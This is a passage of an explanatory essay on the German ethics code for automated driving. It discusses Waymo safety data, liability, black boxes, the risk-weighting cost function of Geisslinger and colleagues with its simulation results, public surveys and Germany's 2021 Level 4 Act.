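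Cyclists need a separate comparison because an overall safety gain could hide an increased risk to them. The IIHS sample contained only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, which put the rate slightly above the human one but was far too few to show a difference. In Waymo's larger data set, 9 crashes injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate. This is good evidence that the overall gain has not made cyclists less safe.

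Waymo's cars therefore seem to meet Lütge's condition for injuries on the city streets where they have driven. The result can't be transferred to other manufacturers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), no other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't work out their crash rates. The comparisons also left out motorways, and Waymo's cities have hardly any snow, so a German authority can't learn much from the result about either.

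### How much safer is safe enough?

The commission raised this question in its report but did not answer it. Rule 2 sets only a minimum, and "human driving" is ambiguous. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car could drive better than average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate but warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a vehicle "safe".

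There is a good argument for a low threshold. Another RAND study, cited by Waymo, modelled the choice between introducing cars only slightly safer than people and waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early introduction prevented more harm. But the commission asked what level of safety society would accept, which is partly a question about trust. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise taxi dragged another. These two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and end both companies' programmes. Cars only slightly safer than people may be withdrawn after their first well-publicised death, and would then prevent no harm.

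### The right to switch automation off

Lütge said in an interview that engineers had warned the commission that driving becomes less safe when humans intervene. He still held that people have "a basic right not to be obliged to submit to technology" and concluded that "it must be possible to deactivate automated control".

One objection is that drivers who switch the system off also endanger other people. If private cars one day performed as well as Waymo's did in the IIHS study, an average driver who took over would roughly triple the car's rate of reportable crashes. Other road users, such as cyclists, would bear part of that risk without having chosen it.

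Much of the commission's argument doesn't answer this objection. The commission defended the freedom to make "objectively unreasonable" decisions, such as driving more aggressively, and objected to a state that forces citizens to be safe supposedly for their own good. This argument against paternalism doesn't apply to protecting a cyclist from someone else's driving. The problem is clearest in the commission's discussion of a car that refuses to start because its driver has not taken a required break. It insisted that people must keep the right to decide whether to drive while tired, although a tired driver endangers everyone nearby.

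The commission's better reply was that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom". Societies already accept some danger from other people's driving, even though they could cut deaths sharply by banning private cars or limiting them to walking pace. The commission wanted acceptable danger to be decided democratically, within the limits of fundamental rights. Under Rule 4, one person's freedom must also be balanced against the freedom and safety of others. On that view, the right to switch off the automated system can't be absolute. As the safety gap between automated and human driving grows, a parliament would have stronger grounds for restricting that right, at least in places with many pedestrians and cyclists.

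Lütge's claim is also easier to defend for some kinds of switching off than for others. Someone who decides before a trip to drive manually, or who asks the car to pull over, has refused to submit to technology without having to seize the wheel during an emergency, when intervening is probably most dangerous. In a taxi without driving controls, passengers can exercise the right only by stopping the car and getting out, or by not taking it at all.

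The right could also become worthless if people stop using it. The commission worried that people who no longer drive would lose the skill, and with it any real ability to act on their own.

### From the driver to the manufacturer

When the interviewer asked whether it was acceptable to shift human responsibility to technology, Lütge replied that responsibility shifts to the technology's manufacturers and operators. Rule 10 also includes public bodies. Rule 11 bases the duty to keep improving delivered systems on ordinary product liability and limits that duty to what is technically possible and reasonable. Lütge's article also cites a 2015 report in *Fortune* that Volvo would accept all liability for its cars in autonomous mode, which goes further than these rules.

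It is harder to tell who is responsible when a car is connected, because the car may depend on a mapping company, a mobile network and roadside equipment. The commission proposed that manufacturers should answer for the safety-related data their vehicles use, even when they buy it from others, and that network operators could answer for transmitting it reliably. A map supplier would have to guarantee that its maps are as accurate as the manufacturer requires.

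The commission did not want manufacturers to pay for every death. It compared crash software with airbags. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did all it reasonably could to reduce the risk. This standard is fairly generous to carmakers, two of which had executives on the commission. It also leaves the shift in Rule 10 incomplete. When no manufacturer is at fault, the victim must claim against somebody else, and German law at the time placed the final risk of an accident on the vehicle's keeper or driver.

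Software that keeps learning after the sale creates a further difficulty, because each car gradually becomes different from the one the authorities approved. The commission wanted to keep such software out of safety-critical functions until there was enough certainty that it could judge situations correctly. Meanwhile, the software could adapt the car to its driver's habits.

### Black boxes and sudden handovers

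If responsibility depends on who is driving, there must be a way to tell who was driving at the moment of a crash. Lütge therefore wanted a "black box" to document every journey. Rule 16 calls for a narrower record of how responsibility was divided, especially at handovers. Lütge's version would provide better evidence, but it would also show where people go, and the commission warned elsewhere against the total surveillance of road users.

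A record of who was in control would not be enough to assign blame fairly. If a system recognised a hopeless situation and returned control to the driver one second before impact, the black box would correctly show the human in charge, and the manufacturer could blame someone who had no time to react. Lütge said that the commission did not want systems to hand over suddenly "for whatever reason". Rules 17 and 19 are meant to prevent this by making the car itself deal with an emergency. The commission added that drivers who had to expect a sudden handover would get no benefit from automation, because they could never stop watching the road.

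American regulators deal with the same problem when they collect crash data. As Teoh and colleagues explain, companies must report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so switching off at the last moment doesn't keep the crash out of the data.

### A neutral body

When asked about manufacturers that might each program a different response to the same situation, Lütge proposed a neutral body. It would keep a catalogue of traffic scenarios with generally accepted standards and could test vehicles before sale.

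Rule 8 of the code suggests a public agency, possibly a federal accident investigation bureau, to process the lessons of crashes. Rule 18 recommends a central catalogue of driving situations at a neutral body, which would use it to develop standards and possibly acceptance tests. The commission imagined manufacturers submitting situations that their cars had misread, including those in which the automation had switched itself off, so that other manufacturers' cars could be tested on them too.

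Such a catalogue would help with the problem Kalra and Paddock identified, because testers can repeat a rare and dangerous situation as often as they like without waiting for it to occur on the road. Waymo has done this with reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A neutral body could run such tests on every manufacturer's cars and choose the cases itself. It would have to keep adding new ones, or manufacturers might design their software to pass the known tests. Combining all the tasks in one organisation has a drawback, since a body that approves vehicles before sale should not be the only one to investigate their crashes.

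Experience in the United States supports giving someone the job of collecting the data. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and work from descriptions that companies had partly blacked out. They recommended compulsory mileage reports and a single standard record for each crash, and warned that reading the descriptions by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

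## How did Lütge and his co-authors develop the code after 2017?

After 2017, Lütge worked with engineers from TUM on how to weigh the severity of harm against its probability, which the commission's ranking of harms had left open. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021), Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues tried to turn the code's principles into mathematics that a car's software could use. Lütge is the fourth of the five authors. Maximilian Geisslinger, an automotive engineer, had the idea and contributed much of the content, while Lütge helped to plan the research project and revised the text. Lütge put his name to the paper, but he would not necessarily have written the same thing alone.

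### From rare dilemmas to everyday risk

Geisslinger and colleagues argue that the trolley problem is a poor model of automated driving because it has only two outcomes and both are certain. A car's software can't predict exactly what will happen, and it can choose among countless trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point along it. The software generates many possible trajectories, predicts what other road users will do, scores each trajectory and follows the one with the best score. It repeats this many times a second, so it makes the same kind of choice on a quiet road as just before a crash.

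These choices distribute risk even when nothing goes wrong. When a car drives between a truck and a cyclist, moving away from the truck makes its passengers safer but puts the cyclist in more danger. Manufacturers have a reason to favour the passengers, who are their customers. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a 2014 Google patent for positioning a car in its lane to reduce its own risk, and a 2016 report that Mercedes-Benz would put its passengers before pedestrians. They compare such designs with bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, which the European Union banned because they made crashes more dangerous for people outside the vehicle.

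They found the usual ways of programming ethics unsatisfactory. Fixed rules are easy to explain, but a car that ignores probabilities may do something dangerous to follow a rule, and engineers would have to foresee every unusual case. A utilitarian design, which minimises total harm, suits computers and covers most situations, but it lets the car sacrifice one person to benefit others. A car could also learn from human drivers, but it would pick up common behaviour whether or not it was right, and its decisions would be hard to explain.

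Lütge and his co-authors chose the ethics of risk, which judges actions by how they distribute the probability and severity of harm among people. This is only a partial break with utilitarianism, because one of the three principles they adopted is utilitarian.

### The cost function

For each person *i* and each trajectory *u*, the risk is

Rᵢ(u) = pᵢ(u) × Hᵢ(u).

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm the person would suffer in it, from 0 for none to 1 for the worst. The software estimates harm from the type of road user, the masses involved, the difference in speed and the angle of impact, and it uses no personal features.

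Geisslinger and colleagues' framework also doesn't distinguish death from serious injury, because present technology can't predict which will occur. They conclude that it therefore doesn't have to weigh one against the other. This conclusion is unwarranted, because a scale that gives both the same value treats them as equally bad, whereas the commission ranked death as worse.

Three costs follow from these quantities:

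- J_B is the sum of everyone's risks. Keeping it low means the least total risk, which the paper calls the Bayes principle.
- J_E is the sum of the differences |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| between every pair of people. Keeping it low means equal treatment.
- J_M is the largest single harm Hᵢ, however unlikely. Keeping it low gives priority to the worst-off, which is known as the maximin principle.

The car follows the trajectory with the lowest value of

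J_total = (w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M) × γᵗ.

The three *w*'s are weights that set how much each principle counts. The variable *t* is the number of time steps until the danger arises, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1, which makes later risks count for less because the car still has time to avoid them.

Each principle gives absurd results on its own. Minimising total risk ignores who bears it. Under the equality principle, two certain deaths are better than a 1% chance that one of the two people suffers a scratch. Under the maximin principle, the certainty of a 0.99 harm to any number of people is better than a 1% chance of a harm of 1 to one person.

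An invented emergency shows how the weights work. On trajectory A the car may hit a cyclist, and on trajectory B it may hit a van. The danger is immediate, so the discount factor has no effect.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0 |
| Risk to the car's passenger | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Risk to the van driver | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
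| J_B (total risk) | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| J_E (inequality) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| J_M (largest harm) | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If the weights are 0.8 for total risk and 0.1 for each of the others, A has the lower weighted sum (0.52, against 0.59 for B), so the car endangers the cyclist. If all three weights are one third, B has the lower sum (0.57, against 0.68 for A), and the car steers towards the van. As long as the other two weights are equal, the car switches from A to B when the weight for total risk, w_B, falls below 0.625.

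The example also shows a flaw in the formula. Suppose every collision is a hundred times less likely, as on an ordinary drive. J_B and J_E fall to a hundredth of their earlier values, but J_M stays the same because it ignores probability. With the first set of weights, A's total is now 0.084 and B's is 0.055, so the car switches to B, although A still has the lower total risk by the same proportion. In everyday traffic the worst-case term would outweigh the other two. Geisslinger's later planner corrects for this by raising the largest harm to a power, which brings it into the same range as the other terms.

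### Does such weighing respect Rule 9?

Geisslinger and colleagues defend their function in the same way the commission defended general programming. They argue that the function works from probabilities, before anyone knows who the victims will be, and add that Lütge emphasised this point in his 2017 article. The defence is convincing for an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre, in which the car only decides how much room to leave and nobody selects a victim.

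Geisslinger and colleagues' approach is less convincing just before a crash. When they apply their function to the trolley problem, total risk is 1 if the car hits one person and 5 if it hits five, while the other two costs are the same either way. Any positive weight on total risk (w_B) therefore makes the car hit the one person. They consider this in line with human intuition, but the commission could not agree on this kind of choice.

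The function also lacks the protection that the fourth sentence of Rule 9 gives to uninvolved people, such as a pedestrian on the pavement. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that they left out responsibility and suggest that a later version could at least favour pedestrians and cyclists, who bring less danger into traffic.

The equality principle doesn't match the commission's reasoning either. The commission wanted programming to reduce everyone's risk equally, whereas J_E favours equal levels of risk. If a cyclist's risk is 0.4 and a passenger's is 0.1, lowering both by 0.05 satisfies the commission but leaves the gap at 0.3. Shifting 0.1 from the cyclist to the passenger narrows the gap to 0.1 but raises the passenger's risk to 0.2.

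Who sets the weights therefore matters a great deal. Geisslinger and colleagues left room for either a mandatory setting for all cars or a personal one. Gogoll and Müller had defended a mandatory setting as best for society. Giuseppe Contissa and two colleagues proposed a personal one, an "ethical knob" that owners could turn from altruist to egoist, paying a higher insurance premium for a selfish setting.

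The mandatory setting is easier to reconcile with the code. A premium may compensate a cyclist after a crash, but the car's owner has still chosen a higher risk for the cyclist. The commission also wanted democratic decisions about how much danger is acceptable, and setting the weights is such a decision.

### The later planner

Geisslinger, Poszler and Markus Lienkamp later built a working planner. Lütge was not an author of the paper describing it, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following February. The three used American crash data to estimate harm, with separate models for people protected by a vehicle and people without that protection.

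They also added two principles. The first sets a maximum acceptable risk. For example, the car stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would exceed that maximum. The second, responsibility, gives less weight to the risk to someone who breaks a traffic rule, but that risk still counts.

The team tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, many of them designed to be critical. They compared it with a selfish planner that protects only its own car and a standard one that ignores risk. When the team weighted the principles equally, their planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one. In the simulated crashes, however, the two planners caused similar harm to other road users. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the team could not test the responsibility principle.

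In a 2024 doctoral thesis at TUM, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger then took the weights from an online survey. Participants answered nine questions about how to divide risk between two strangers. The average weights of the 247 people whose answers counted were 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. Most of them were men in their twenties, so the averages are weak evidence of what the public wants. Geisslinger described the average as a compromise rather than a consensus. The table gives the total harm in the simulated crashes, on the scale from 0 to 1 per person.

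| Planner | Automated car | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Three principles, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

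Most of the gain comes from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner nearly halves the total. Compared with the selfish planner, the combined one more than halves the harm to pedestrians and cyclists, while slightly increasing the harm to the car's passengers. But a planner that only minimises total risk protects pedestrians and cyclists almost as well and does slightly better overall. In these scenarios, the two principles meant to make the distribution fairer add very little. The maximum acceptable risk has a larger effect, lowering the combined planner's total from 15.21 to 12.00 at its best setting.

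Compared with the planner that ignores risk, the combined planner lowers harm by 81% for pedestrians and cyclists but by only 23% for the automated car. These results don't support Geisslinger's claim that the method meets the commission's condition of reducing every road user's risk to the same extent. Everyone does benefit, however, which may be what matters morally.

All these results come from simulation. According to TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023), the researchers planned to try the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

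### What Germans want from a car in traffic

Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked Germans directly about sharing risk in a larger survey, reported in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could move it sideways in 99 steps. A collision became more likely the further the car moved from the middle, and any collision would kill everyone involved. Of 4,104 people in a representative sample, only the 1,807 who answered both control questions correctly took part, so the final group may have been less representative.

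On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, by about two steps for each extra passenger. They accepted a higher chance of a crash in return for a lower chance of a worse one. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car. In earlier surveys, where the outcomes were certain, people had preferred to ride in cars that protected them regardless of the harm to others. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant.

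Lütge and his co-authors had objected to the Moral Machine partly because its outcomes were certain. The survey avoids that objection, but their argument from human rights still applies, because a majority can't vote to remove a minority's protection. Krügel (2024) replied, in a doctoral thesis of the same title for which Lütge was the second examiner, that road users should have a say in which risks are acceptable. Both positions can be right if public preferences help to set the weights within legal limits.

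Geisslinger and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a car can't tell how many people are in another vehicle. Software could therefore give cyclists more room, but it could not yet follow the stronger preference for protecting cars carrying more people.

### The institute and the industry guidelines

The 2021 paper and the later planner received funding from TUM's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, which Lütge has directed since 2019. He told Porsche's magazine that he wanted business, politics and civil society to jointly develop guidelines for specific uses of AI, much as the commission had done for cars. Facebook funded the institute's launch, and critics questioned whether it could be independent. The university replied that the money came with no conditions on the research. Facebook had no obvious stake in how a car passes a cyclist, so the objection is weaker for this work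 than for research on social media.

Lütge is also the first author of ethical guidelines for the car industry, published in 2021 under the name of AI4People, a European project on AI ethics. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp cite the guidelines for two features of their planner. It puts safety above speed and comfort when no acceptable trajectory is left, and it separately treats people who are not protected by a vehicle.

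### The 2021 Act

The government had promised in 2017 to make three of the code's principles for crashes binding, and the 2021 Act contains all of them. Kriebitz and colleagues explain that the Act requires a Level 4 vehicle to have a system that prevents and reduces accidents. If the system can't avoid all harm, it must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering someone's life, it may not weigh people by personal features. Neither the government's list nor these rules include the ban on offsetting victims or the permission for general programming.

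The Act replaces the driver with a human technical supervisor, who need not watch the vehicle all the time but can approve manoeuvres it proposes and switch it off remotely. The vehicle must guard against instructions from the supervisor that would endanger others. If something goes wrong, it must stop by itself in the safest possible place and turn on its hazard lights. This puts into law the code's requirement that a vehicle reach a safe condition without human help.

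Responsibility shifts in the direction the commission proposed. Manufacturers must assess risks, provide training and detect hacking, while owners must maintain the vehicle and keep it up to date. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can request data such as location, speed and alternative manoeuvres, partly for accident research.

Kriebitz, Max and Lütge welcomed the Act as a cautious first step but criticised it for treating unavoidable crashes in less detail than the code does. The Act doesn't define "personal characteristics". They ask whether a car that must hit either a jaywalker or a pedestrian who obeyed the law may take that difference into account, and they doubt that obeying the law is a characteristic like age or gender. The answer matters for the later planner because its responsibility principle would give the jaywalker's risk less weight.

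They also wanted a clear statement on whether a car may consider how many people it would hit. They found it plausible that the Act follows the commission and the Constitutional Court in rejecting the offsetting of lives. That reading is hard to reconcile with the paper Lütge had co-written a year earlier, in which any positive weight on total risk makes the car hit one person to spare five. The two positions are compatible if the law prohibits counting people in a dilemma but allows it in everyday risk planning. However, the planner uses one formula for both, and an engineer would need to know which situations count as dilemmas. The three authors wanted public institutions to decide this because companies lack the moral legitimacy to do so.

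Geisslinger's thesis lists the main ethical requirements of the European rules from August 2022. They repeat the German ban on weighing people by personal characteristics and add that a car may not put its passengers' lives above those of people outside it. The added requirement rules out the selfish planner and the egoist end of the ethical knob. None of the listed requirements deals with the number of victims.

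### Level 4 services in 2026

Driverless services have been slow to appear since the law was passed. The University of St. Gallen's *IMO Mobileye Robotaxi Report 2026* (2026) found that it was still hardly possible to use a self-driving car on public roads in Europe. Schäfer (2026) reported in *VW's autonomous future* that Volkswagen and its ride-sharing company MOIA were still testing automated vans in Hamburg's city traffic in May 2026. Passengers book the vans through an app and share the ride.

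Kriebitz and colleagues thought the gaps in the Act were not urgent as long as it covered only a few vehicles in limited areas. This will change if Volkswagen carries out its plans for 10,000 or more robotaxis (Fortune, 2025).
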